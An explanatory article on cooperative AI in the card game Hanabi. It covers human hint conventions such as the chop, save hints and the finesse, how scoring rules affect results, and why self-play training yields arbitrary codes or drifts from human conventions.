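# Training cooperative card players that people can understand: human signalling conventions and how optimising for score erodes them

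## Hanabi, its hints, and how learned players are trained and scored

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Antoine Bauza designed it, and it won the Spiel des Jahres board-game prize in 2013. Players learn about their own cards mainly through a limited supply of hints. Experienced players share conventions that let them infer more from a hint than its literal content. A convention is a shared way of giving and reading signals that works because the partners all follow it, though a different one could also have worked. Bridge partners similarly use conventions to describe their hands through their bids.

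A computer program that learns Hanabi by playing with copies of itself develops signals that usually differ from the ones people use. It can come close to a perfect score with its copies but fail with a human partner. Training the program on human games first helps, but further training for score can gradually erode the human conventions.

### Rules of the two-player game

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only their partner can see. Together the players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. They begin with eight hint tokens and three lives, and on each turn a player must give a hint, discard a card or play one.

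Giving a hint uses one token. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. At least one card must match, and the partner also learns that the others do not. Discarding a card recovers one token, and is allowed only when the team has fewer than eight. A player may play a card without knowing anything about it. If it is the next card for its colour, it joins the stack and earns a point, and a 5 also recovers a token if one is missing. Otherwise, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. After playing or discarding, the player draws a replacement.

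The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and each player has taken one last turn. The maximum score is 25, one point for each card in the stacks. Some shuffles make 25 impossible, as Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) note in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, which introduced a benchmark for play with human-like partners. Mistakes can also lower the maximum during a game. For example, if both green 2s are discarded, the team can no longer score the four points for the green 2, 3, 4 and 5.

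Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. Giving the colour and rank of 25 cards one at a time would take 50 hints. Hints that point out several cards at once reduce that number, but the team still has too few to identify every card before someone plays it.

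### What a hint conveys beyond its literal content

The literal content of a hint is what the rules alone guarantee, before any inference about why the partner chose it. Suppose Alice and Bob have just started a game and no stack exists yet. Bob holds one red card, a 1. Alice points to it and says it is red.

Bob sees no red cards in Alice's hand, so as far as he knows the card could be any of the ten reds. Three of those are 1s. If he went only by what the hint literally says, playing the card would fail seven times in ten, and he ought to wait for a second hint. Bob plays it anyway, which saves a hint token. He reasons that Alice could have given other hints and had little reason to single out a card he could not use yet.

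Bard and colleagues describe a four-player version of this exchange, and report that even beginners reason this way in their first game. The rules don't require Bob's reading, though. A colour hint could also mean "keep this card for later", as long as both players knew it. If Alice hints at a red 4 to mean "keep" and Bob takes the hint to mean "play", he will play the card onto an empty table and the team will lose a life.

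Rank hints leave similar gaps. Will's blog post *Hanabi* gives the example of a player who learns at the start of the game which cards are 1s. The first 1 is safe to play, but the second might be the same colour. Suppose the player holds two 1s, sees none in the partner's hand, and plays one that turns out to be red. The other is one of 14 unseen 1s, two of them red, so playing it fails one time in seven. Proving that it is safe would take another hint. Will describes players who learn to play all their 1s and trust the partner to step in if one is a duplicate.

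The same kind of counting works at any point in a game. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) counts the deals consistent with the hints and the visible cards, then calculates the share in which a given card would fail if played. It leaves out any inference about why the partner gave a hint.

### Strict and partial scoring

Researchers do not all score a lost game the same way. Under strict scoring, which follows the published rules, a team that loses its third life gets zero, while under partial scoring it keeps the points for the cards it had already played. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) uses partial scoring, with 0 to 24 points for a defeat, and Bard and colleagues note that much of the research before theirs did the same.

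The choice can change a result. Fukushima and colleagues scored the same two-player games both ways:

| Players | Mean, strict | Mean, partial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two people | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| A person and a program | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| Two programs | 10.7 | 11.7 |

The mixed pairs score 3.5 points lower than the pairs of programs under strict scoring and 0.4 points higher under partial scoring, though the 0.4-point difference is well within sampling error. The results depend on the scoring rule because 57.4% of the mixed games ended on a third failed play, compared with 26.0% of the games between programs. The two groups of games used different hand-written programs, so the table is stronger evidence about scoring rules than about who plays better.

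Bard and colleagues expect the scoring rule to matter little when a program plays with its own copy, since the copy does not misread the program's moves. They found that the rule matters a great deal with unfamiliar partners. A partial score from one paper is therefore hard to compare with a strict score from another when the partners are unfamiliar.

### Policies, rewards and the distance between two policies

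A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a program uses to choose its moves. It takes the history τ of what the player has seen and done, and outputs a probability π(a | τ) for each possible action a. In two-player Hanabi, a player has at most 20 possible actions on a turn: playing one of five cards, discarding one of five cards, naming one of five colours, or naming one of five ranks.

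In reinforcement learning, a program plays many games and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. In Hanabi the reward comes from the score, and both players receive the same reward. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}r_H\right],$$

where 𝔼 is the average over games in which both players follow π, r₁ is the reward after the first move, r₂ the reward after the second and so on, H is the number of moves in the game, and γ is a discount factor, often 0.99, that makes later points count slightly less. Nothing in this formula mentions how the players signal to each other. Two policies with very different signals can have the same return.

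To tell such policies apart, or to hold one near the other, researchers need a measure of how far their action probabilities differ. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{a}P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Take a situation with two options, in which people play the hinted card 90% of the time and discard 10% of the time, while a trained policy does each half of the time. Then

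$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37.$$

If training pushes the policy's probability of playing the card down to 1%, the divergence rises to about 3.82. The divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of making a move that people make approaches zero.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the trained policy first, the 50–50 example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, and the largest penalties fall on moves that the policy makes but people almost never make. Dizdarević and colleagues put the human-like policy first when they trained their human-like partners. For a whole game, the divergence is averaged over the situations that arise, so a small average can hide a large change in a rare situation.

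### Self-play, cross-play and play with people

In self-play, a policy's partner is a copy of itself. The term covers both a way of training and a way of testing. In cross-play, a policy plays with a partner it did not train with. If J(π, σ) is the expected score when π sits in the first seat and σ in the second, the self-play score of π is J(π, π), and the cross-play score of the pair is the average over both seatings:

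$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi,\sigma)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi,\sigma)+J(\sigma,\pi)\right].$$

Inter-seed cross-play, a narrower test, pairs policies from separate training runs of one method. Each run depends on a random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, so the same method can produce different policies. A low score means that the method picks its signals more or less by accident. A high score means that the runs agree with one another, but they may agree on signals no person would recognise. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a high score as necessary but not sufficient for playing well with strangers.

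The most important test for a program meant to have human partners is play with people, which is also the hardest test to run. Bard and colleagues mention that it is hard to recruit players and to collect enough games before they tire. People also pick up cues outside the rules, such as how long a partner takes to move, and online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records.

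### The 2019 Hanabi challenge

In chess, Go and two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss. This had made them manageable for researchers, because a program that finds an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by deviating alone, is guaranteed a minimum result against any opponent. Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a research benchmark because it offers no such guarantee. The value of a strategy in Hanabi depends on what the partner does. Players can communicate only through the game's moves. Every hint uses up a turn and a token, and every play or discard can also be a signal.

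Bard and colleagues set two challenges. The first is self-play, which resembles play between regular partners who can agree on their signals in advance. The second, which they call ad-hoc team play, resembles play between strangers, who have little or no such agreement. To test it, they suggested showing a program ten games by its future partners and then scoring it in a single game with them, over at least 1,000 trials.

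The paper's agents scored far worse with unfamiliar partners than with themselves. The best agent from the largest training runs, which lasted 20 billion moves, averaged 22.73 in two-player self-play. The researchers then formed new pairs from ten independently trained agents of the same type, each of which scored about 20 or more with itself. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the new pairs averaged 2 or 3 points. A simple hand-written strategy that gives hints at random averages 5.1.

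The agents had learned incompatible signals. One used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play. These agents did not adapt to their partners or use the ten sample games, so the experiment measured whether their signals happened to match.

### Two stand-ins for human players

Because tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, much of the recent evidence comes from two kinds of artificial partner.

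The first are the human proxies of the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), the benchmark by Dizdarević and colleagues. These are neural networks that first learned from human games and were then trained to score higher, with a penalty for departing from human play. Two of them play the two-player game and two play the three-player game. The 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player human games come from hanab.live, a public website whose community teaches a documented system called the H-Group conventions.

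Researchers cannot download the proxies. They register an experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games per setting through an online service, which makes it harder to tune a program to these particular partners. Dizdarević and colleagues did release 3,079 human games for training. The proxies' most likely move matched the human's 63% of the time in two-player games held back from training. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies in live games with people, which they call the ultimate validation.

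The second stand-in is the Will-Hanabi bot, written by the Will whose blog post appears above. Its project page, *hanabi-bot* by will-hanabi-bot, describes a deterministic program that plays on hanab.live and supports levels 1 to 11 of the H-Group conventions, along with two other systems. It is designed to play with people and tolerates some poor moves, but it relies on its partner following the conventions and does not learn during a game. The bot therefore represents the conventions as written, unlike the proxies, which represent how players on the site actually played, including their mixtures of conventions and their mistakes.

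Chirra and colleagues tested the same two-player policies with both, under strict scoring, and set the bot to level 1. Three of their comparison methods show how much the choice of partner matters:

| Training method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a strong reward for varied moves | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
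| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |

Off-belief learning uses no human games and limits what a player may read into its partner's past actions. All three methods look nearly perfect in self-play. Rewarding varied moves during training made separate runs agree almost completely, but the resulting policies did no better with the human proxies than policies trained by plain self-play.

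The two stand-ins for human partners also give different results. Off-belief learning did fairly well with the proxies but very badly with the bot, which averages 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself. A bot that strictly follows the written conventions is evidently much harder to score well with than a network trained on human games. Only games with people can settle which of the two is closer to an ordinary human partner.

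## Identifying the conventions people use

To keep a policy's conventions human, a builder first needs to know which conventions people use. Game records don't label them. A log may show that Alice named red and Bob then played a card, but the moves could come from a shared rule, a sensible guess or luck.

### Lewis on convention, Grice on implied meaning

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of convention that starts from coordination problems, in which people want their choices to fit together and more than one combination would work. Roughly, a regularity is a convention in a group when its members follow it, expect each other to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that they would have followed if the others had, and all of this must be common knowledge among them. One of Lewis's examples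 is the lantern signal of the American Revolution, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well. Lewis did not require explicit agreement, since precedent can be enough to establish a convention.

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Paul Grice explained how listeners understand more than a speaker's words literally mean, without any special code. If a driver says that the car is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the driver infers that the garage is probably open, because the answer would otherwise be unhelpful. Grice held that a listener must be able to work out this kind of implied meaning from the words, the situation and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating.

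Together the two accounts separate three cases in Hanabi:

- **A literal hint.** Bob already knows that one of his cards is red, and no card is on the table yet. Alice names 1 and touches that card. It must be the red 1, and Bob can play it without wondering why she told him.
- **A helpful hint.** Bob plays the only card that Alice's colour hint touches, as he did with the red 1 in the earlier example. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) describes this as common among people when a player learns of a single blue card. Grice's reasoning is enough to get Bob there.
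- **An agreed signal.** Alice names blue to make Bob play his leftmost card, whatever its colour. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) uses this example to illustrate what agents pick up in self-play. Bob could not work it out from goodwill and the rules. He has to know the code already.

The line between a helpful hint and an agreed signal is not always clear. A player can easily infer that a hint singling out a card means "play it", but "keep it" would also have worked, so the habit also fits Lewis's definition of a convention. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) notes that such conventions can arise between people who never discuss them. The difference matters to some players, and Will has met people who regard conventions agreed in advance as cheating.

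Researchers can't tell from success rates alone which case a play belongs to. If people fail less often than the literal content of the hints would predict, their partners' choice of hints probably carried extra information. But as Fukushima and colleagues point out, a partner who tends to hint at playable cards produces the same result. To identify a convention, researchers also need to know what the players would have done with a different hint, or what they were taught.

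### The main H-Group conventions

For one community, the teaching material is public. H-Group began in 2016 and wrote its conventions down as the list grew. H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* takes about an hour to work through. The examples below use invented hands, with the newest card on the left. At the start of a two-player game, Bob holds:

| Slot 1 (newest) | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 (oldest) |
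|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue 3 | red 1 | green 4 | red 4 | yellow 2 |

**The chop** is the oldest card that no hint has touched, here slot 5. If Bob has nothing to play and no useful hint to give, he discards it. *Hanabi Beginners Guide to the Beginners Guide* traces the name to "chopping block". Choosing the oldest card makes some sense because Alice has had the most time to save it, so her silence suggests that it doesn't matter. Because Alice knows which card Bob will discard next, she also has a deadline for saving it.

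**The focus** is the card that a hint is mainly about. If the hint touches the chop, the chop is the focus. Otherwise, the focus is the leftmost card the hint touches that no earlier hint had touched. Suppose Alice names red, which touches slots 2 and 4. Neither is the chop, and no earlier hint had touched slot 2, so slot 2 is the focus.

**A play hint** is a promise that the focused card can be played, either now or after other cards that the team holds. Bob therefore plays slot 2, the red 1. If his two red cards had been swapped, a hint with the same literal content would have led him to play the red 4 and lose a life, so Alice has to check the order of Bob's cards before she names red.

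**A save hint** tells the partner to keep the chop. If Alice names 2, she touches only slot 5. No 2 is playable yet, so Bob keeps the card and his chop moves to slot 4. H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* restricts save hints to 5s, 2s with no other copy in sight, and critical cards, meaning cards whose other copies are gone. According to MIT ESP's class handout *Hanabi II* (2023), 2s qualify because the second copy might be the last card in the deck, which would make the game nearly impossible to finish.

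Alice must save the yellow 2 by naming its rank. If she names its colour instead, she points to the same card, but Bob reasons that it can't be critical because nobody has discarded anything yet. He takes it for the yellow 1, plays it and loses a life.

**The good touch principle** is that players hint only at cards that the team will eventually play. This rules out duplicates and cards whose stack has already passed them. Suppose the yellow stack has reached 2, and Alice touches a single yellow card in Bob's hand, away from the chop. Bob can see no yellow cards outside the stack, so eight are unaccounted for: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only the 3s are playable, so if Bob relied on the hint's literal content alone, playing the card would fail 75% of the time. Good touch rules out the 1s and the 2, but only two of the remaining five cards are playable, so the risk is still 60%.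 Bob can conclude that he has a 3 because, by convention, a play hint means that the card is playable now.

Other rules cover when to hint at all. Chirra and colleagues turned the basic level into short questions and answers. According to two of the answers, a normal hint must get at least one new card played or saved, and players should use up the available play and save hints before the first discard from the chop.

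Some conventions apply to actions other than hints. In H-Group's *Part 1*, Bob receives a hint at the start of the game that touches 1s in slots 2, 3 and 4. By good touch, all three are playable. He must play them from oldest to newest, starting with slot 4, although players normally start from the left. If he plays slot 3 first, he skips one card, which under the H-Group conventions signals that the next player should keep the card on their chop. A policy that plays three safe cards in an arbitrary order will therefore send H-Group partners false signals.

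### The finesse

Most play hints concern the card they touch. In a finesse, a hint to one player's card makes another player play a card that no hint has touched. Suppose three people are playing, the red stack has reached 2, and nobody has a hinted card. Bob and Cathy hold:

| Player | Slot 1 (newest) | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 (oldest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | red 3 | green 4 | blue 3 | yellow 4 | blue 4 |
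| Cathy | green 3 | red 4 | yellow 3 | blue 3 | green 4 |

*Alice's turn.* Alice names red to Cathy and touches the red 4. It isn't Cathy's chop, so this is a play hint.

On his turn, Bob sees that the red 4 can't go on a stack that has only reached 2. If Alice hasn't made a mistake, someone must hold the red 3. Bob first checks the hinted cards, because a hinted card that could be the red 3 would take precedence. H-Group players call that simpler move a prompt. No hinted card fits, so the red 3 must be one of his own unhinted cards. He plays the leftmost one, slot 1, and it is the red 3.

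Until Bob plays, Cathy has reason to think that her red card is the 3. Bob then plays an unhinted red 3 straight after the red hint to her, so her card must be the red 4. She plays it on her turn.

One hint has put two cards on the table, even though Bob never received a hint about his. But if Bob discards instead of playing, Cathy will still believe she has the red 3 and will lose a life when she plays it. H-Group's *The Finesse* therefore tells players to respond at once in most cases, even if they have something else important to do.

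Bob's reasoning combines the two philosophers' accounts. He infers from Alice's odd hint that someone holds the red 3, which is the kind of inference Grice described. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022) is about moves like Alice's, which a partner can work out without prior agreement. But the rules don't determine which of his five unhinted cards Bob should play, so he needs a convention for that. "Leftmost" is only one option. The MIT ESP handout uses the reverse, with the chop on the left and blind plays from the right.

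Two players have no third person to finesse, but the same rule works within one hand. Suppose no card is on the table and Bob holds:

| Slot 1 (newest) | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 (oldest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red 1 | green 4 | red 2 | blue 3 | yellow 4 |

Alice hints 2, touching slot 3 of Bob's hand. The card isn't on the chop, so she is promising that it can be played, but a 2 can be played only after the 1 of its colour. Bob has no hinted 1, so he plays slot 1, finds that it is the red 1, and concludes that slot 3 is the red 2. Judged only by the hint's literal content, that first play has a 20 in 35 chance (57%) of failing if Bob sees no 1s or 2s in Alice's hand. H-Group's *Examples of the Surreptitious Finesse* includes a longer version, in which one possible reading of an early hint to a 3 is that Bob must first play both a 1 and a 2 from his own unhinted cards.

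### Four tests for a human-like convention

A builder can't preserve every habit in the records, but could use four tests to choose among them: whether people use the convention often, whether they can teach it in words, whether a stranger quickly infers it, and whether a mistake does little damage.

Frequency is the easiest property of a convention to measure, but it can mislead because the cards seldom allow some conventions. In two-player games on hanab.live, plays that directly follow a hint to a different card make up about 4% of all plays, but Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found that people differ most from agents trained by off-belief learning in these plays. Keeping only the common patterns would discard the ones that most distinguish people from these agents. It is better to find the situations where a convention would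 apply, then count how often people use it in them.

Being teachable in words is a weak test on its own, because almost any code passes if it is short enough. All the H-Group conventions pass, but so does "name blue to make your partner play the leftmost card". The test does identify conventions that a builder can write down, check one by one and explain to a new partner.

Asking whether a stranger could infer a hint's meaning separates most machine codes from helpful hints, but this test also excludes much of what experienced people do. One example is the H-Group move called the 5 Color Ejection. Suppose the green stack is at 2, and Alice names green to Cathy, touching a new green 5. For this to be an ordinary play hint, Bob would have to play both the 3 and the 4 from his unhinted cards. H-Group players have agreed that the hint instead tells Bob to immediately play his second unhinted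 card from the left, whatever it is. People invented this convention, wrote it down and taught it to each other, but if a self-play agent had invented it, a researcher would probably have classed it as an incomprehensible machine signal.

People also form arbitrary conventions without a manual. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) had pairs of people play a colour-matching game previously used with baboons. The pairs formed conventions based on arbitrary rankings of the colours, and took longer to do so when they had more information. The fact that a signal is arbitrary is therefore poor evidence that it came from a machine.

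Players tolerate a mistake more readily when a partner can still repair it. When a hint touches several 1s and one is a duplicate, the partner usually has a turn to step in. H-Group players use a "fix" hint in such cases to correct the mistaken inference before the team loses a life. A missed finesse leaves much less time, since Cathy may play the wrong card on the next turn. H-Group players are stricter still about the bluff, in which Alice makes Bob play a card as if in a finesse, but the card is not the one her hint implied. She may bluff only the next player, and only when he would play immediately even if he did not know about bluffs.

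The tests give the most clearly conflicting results for the finesse. It is in the beginner's guide, so people can teach it. But a stranger might work out that someone has the red 3 and still not know which card to play. It also comes up rarely and fails badly when one player misses it. A builder who values easy inference and safety would drop it, but one who wants regular hanab.live players to find the policy competent has to keep it, because those players will give finesses and expect a response.

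The four tests measure different things, so combining them into one score for human-likeness would hide the choice among them. A convention belongs to a group's play if the group uses it often enough when given the chance. Ease of inference shows whether the convention will also work outside the group, and tolerance shows how much harm it does when it fails there.

### Different groups, different conventions

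Experienced players disagree even about the basics. Will's site documents another two-player system, called referential sieve. According to the system's page on *safe actions*, a colour hint that touches slot 2 normally means that Bob should play slot 1. Suppose Bob starts a game with a red 1 in slot 1 and his only blue card, a blue 3, in slot 2, and Alice names blue. Bob plays the red 1 and scores a point if he follows referential sieve, but he plays the blue 3 and loses a life if he follows the H-Group conventions.

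The systems also protect cards differently. An H-Group player touches the card on the partner's chop with a save hint. *Basic Principles* explains that in referential sieve, Alice can instead keep Bob from discarding by giving him something safe to do, such as playing a card. Both systems follow the good touch principle. According to *2p review*, a comparison of the two, one advantage of the H-Group system is that players can ask for a play with either a colour or a rank hint, which gives them more choice about which card to get.

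Hanabi players on Board Game Arena, a large online board game site, have no common system of conventions. The site's *Tips hanabi* advises players to discuss conventions beforehand and warns that a game will fail if they mix them. Whoever opens a table can display the convention they want to play. The site's contributors have argued over what to teach, and in *Post changes in the Hanabi forum before editing*, one objects to presenting novices with conventions that very few players use.

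Players on hanab.live don't all play alike either. Dizdarević and colleagues describe the H-Group conventions as a collection of techniques that players learn, mix and adapt, often within a single game. Players also adjust to their partners: according to H-Group's *learning path*, members keep to the beginner's guide when they play with newcomers and introduce special moves later. Experts apply the conventions flexibly. *the depth of hanabi* (2023), a blog post by a player who moved from casual games to the H-Group conventions, describes harder variants in which following conventions too rigidly no longer works.

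Casual games around a table differ more. The same blog post describes in-person play that relied on guesswork and remembering old hints, whereas H-Group players learn to write a note on their cards after every hint. In *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi*, Sidji and colleagues (2023) observed three groups of mixed skill and catalogued what the players did beyond reasoning about hints. They handled and arranged their physical cards in useful ways, settled into roles, and kept renegotiating what the rules allowed. MediaCommons' *Watch what you (don't) say* describes another table, where the chatter around hints built up a temporary code for the session.

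An online log records none of this. A policy that can only play, discard or hint also cannot raise an eyebrow or ask whether a remark is allowed. It therefore lacks part of what makes casual play work, and its partners will get less communication than they are used to.

Human players don't all share one set of conventions, so a builder has to specify which people the policy is for. Regular hanab.live players are the convenient choice because their conventions are documented and their games are public. Fukushima and Puphal found nearly the same pattern of convention use in two separately collected sets of these games, which suggests that the community is fairly consistent. They also stress that the games represent play by people who have been taught conventions, not typical human play.

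For partners who may never have heard of H-Group, the members' practice with newcomers is a sensible starting point, though even the beginner's guide includes the finesse. The policy should give hints that strangers can work out and be equally careful about what it infers from theirs. For example, a newcomer may name red to Cathy just to tell her about her red 4. If the policy is in Bob's seat and treats that hint as a finesse, it will play an unknown card and probably lose a life.

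The choice of group also limits what a test can show. The human proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot both represent the hanab.live community, so a policy built for casual players could do badly with these partners and still suit the people it was built for.

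## Why training for score departs from human conventions

A policy trained only for score may never acquire human conventions if training starts from random moves. If its training instead starts from a clone, which is a policy that has learned to predict the moves in human games, it has the conventions at the start but may lose them later, which is called convention drift.

The two failures need different explanations. A policy that starts from random moves has to develop some code, and the score does little to favour the human one. A clone starts with a code that already works, so something must make it depart from that code.

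### A game with two signals

A game with one speaker, one listener and two signals is enough to show the first failure. Alice sees whether Bob should play his card or keep it, and gives him signal A or signal B. Under one code, A means "play" and B means "keep". Under the opposite code, A means "keep" and B means "play". Let p be the probability that Alice uses the first code, and q the probability that Bob reads her signal by it. The team scores 1 if Bob reads the signal correctly and 0 if he doesn't. He reads it correctly when both use the first code or both use the opposite one, so the expected score is

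$$J(p,q)=pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

Either code gives a perfect score if both players use it. If p and q are both 1/2, the signals carry no information and the score is 1/2.

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning repeatedly moves each probability a little in the direction that raises the score. The derivatives of J give that direction:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=2q-1,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=2p-1.$$

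If Bob favours the first code (q is above 1/2), Alice gains by favouring it too, which in turn strengthens Bob's preference. The two runs below start with both codes almost equally likely. Each update adds 0.1 times the derivative to each probability, keeping it between 0 and 1.

| Updates | Run 1: p, q | Run 2: p, q |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.48, 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.41, 0.41 |
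| 20 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The runs end with opposite codes. Which code a run ends with depends only on whether p + q starts above or below 1. Alice and Bob from the same run score 1 together, but Alice from one run and Bob from the other score 0. Over many runs with random starts, half of all pairs would match, so the average score would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

A human partner's code doesn't appear in J either, so a training run matches it only by luck. With ten independent two-way choices like this one, one run in 1,024 would match a given partner on all ten.

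*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes a similar experiment with Tiny Hanabi, a toy game in which one player's signal can come to mean either of two actions. It reports 30 self-play runs from different random starting points, each trained for 10,000 iterations with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker research, instead of the simple updates above. Players from separate runs still learned incompatible codes.

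### Plain self-play in Hanabi

The full game shows the same pattern, though less clearly. In two-player games, the four plain self-play policies that Chirra and colleagues tested averaged 24.53 points with copies of themselves but only 15.63 with each other, 13.60 with the human proxies and 3.96 with the Will-Hanabi bot.

The standard error was 0.02 for the self-play score and 2.13 for the inter-seed score. The larger error would be expected if some pairs happened to share a code and others didn't. Four policies form only six pairs, so more runs could change the inter-seed average considerably.

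Separate runs don't always disagree. With more than two players, the plain self-play policies worked almost perfectly with each other and still did badly with the bot:

| Players | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 24.66 | 24.59 | 7.18 |
| 4 | 24.54 | 24.43 | 8.85 |
| 5 | 23.70 | 23.60 | 11.94 |

In the two-signal game, runs agree if they all start on the same side of the dividing line. Bard and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Rainbow, a learning method they tried in 2019, whose separate runs converged on nearly the same play, mostly using rank hints to mark the newest card as playable. Rainbow explores heavily at first and loses all three lives in every early game. Its estimates of what each move is worth therefore fall towards zero in every run, so the runs may in effect start learning from the same point. The agent also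 remembers only the last move, which limits the codes it can learn.

Play with people gives a similar result. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects earlier results, including those for a self-play agent that scored 24.0 with itself, 21.1 in cross-play and 9.2 with people. These figures come from studies with different conditions, so the size of the drop is only approximate.

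The policies can score well without ever using some human conventions. In three-player games, Chirra and colleagues counted the turns on which a player could have started a simple finesse. Their plain self-play policies had such a chance on 0.18% of turns and never took it, while the Will-Hanabi bot took 56.5% of its chances. The self-play policies still averaged 24.66 out of 25, so using the finesse could have raised their average by at most 0.34 points.

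Off-belief learning leaves out related conventions. Fukushima and Puphal found that when people played a card right after a colour hint about a different card, the plays failed 61.3 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints would predict. For level 5, the highest level of off-belief learning they tested, the difference was 13.7 percentage points. That policy still scored 24.16 on average, compared with 18.52 in the human games, so a policy can outscore most people without learning what they mean by such a hint.

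### What the learned codes look like

Some learned codes are simple but arbitrary, such as the one Bard and colleagues' agent used to mark the fourth card for discarding. After a colour hint, the agent discarded that card about 40% of the time, whichever colour its partner had named, compared with 10% of the time across all turns.

*Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* gives the example of a yellow hint that means the fifth card is playable. A variant of self-play prevented codes that depend on a particular colour, but still sometimes produced a code in which any colour hint meant "play the fifth card". Treating all colours alike removes one source of arbitrariness but leaves others, such as the choice between colour and rank or between card positions.

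Other codes are subtler. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes the training of a strong two-player bot and includes an observer's notes on its games. In one game, a discard implied that a particular card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red. Presumably the bot would have made a different move if the card had been another colour.

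Self-play can produce conventions that people can't follow. The observer points out that nothing stops a bot's conventions from changing completely with the turn number modulo 3. In practice, though, most of this bot's conventions seemed consistent and sensible, and only a few of its hints struck the observer as weird.

### Hat guessing

Sometimes a code looks alien because it is efficient. Cox and colleagues designed such a code for five players in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015), borrowing from puzzles in which people must work out the colour of their own hats from what others say.

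Each player holds four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Everyone uses the same rules to decide the best move for any hand they can see, and gives that move a number. Numbers 0 to 3 mean playing cards 1 to 4, in order, and numbers 4 to 7 mean discarding them.

Suppose Alice is about to give a hint, and Bob, Cathy, Dan and Emma sit in order to her left. She adds up the numbers for their four hands, divides by 8 and keeps the remainder. If the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3, she gives a rank hint to Bob, Cathy, Dan or Emma respectively. If it is 4, 5, 6 or 7, she gives a colour hint to one of them, in the same order.

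In the paper's example, the numbers are 0, 4, 0 and 2. They add up to 6, so Alice gives Dan a colour hint. Each of the others knows from this that the total is 6, subtracts the numbers for the three hands they can see, and gets their own:

| Player | Sum of the other three hands | Own number | Move |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Bob | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play card 1 |
| Cathy | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Discard card 1 |
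| Dan | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play card 1 |
| Emma | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Play card 3 |

It doesn't matter which colour Alice names or which of Dan's cards she touches. Now suppose Emma's best move is to discard card 2, which is move number 5. The total becomes 9, the remainder is 1, and Alice gives Cathy a rank hint instead. Bob, Cathy and Dan should do exactly what they would have done before, but the hint is of a different type and goes to a different player.

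The code needs fewer hints because each one informs four players at once. Choosing among eight kinds of hint conveys three bits of information. Each of the four players combines those bits with the different set of hands they can see, and learns three bits about their own hand.

In a million simulated games, this strategy averaged 23.00 points. A more elaborate version, in which hints narrow down what each card could be, averaged 24.68 and reached a perfect score in 76% of games. Players who cheated by looking at their own cards averaged 24.87.

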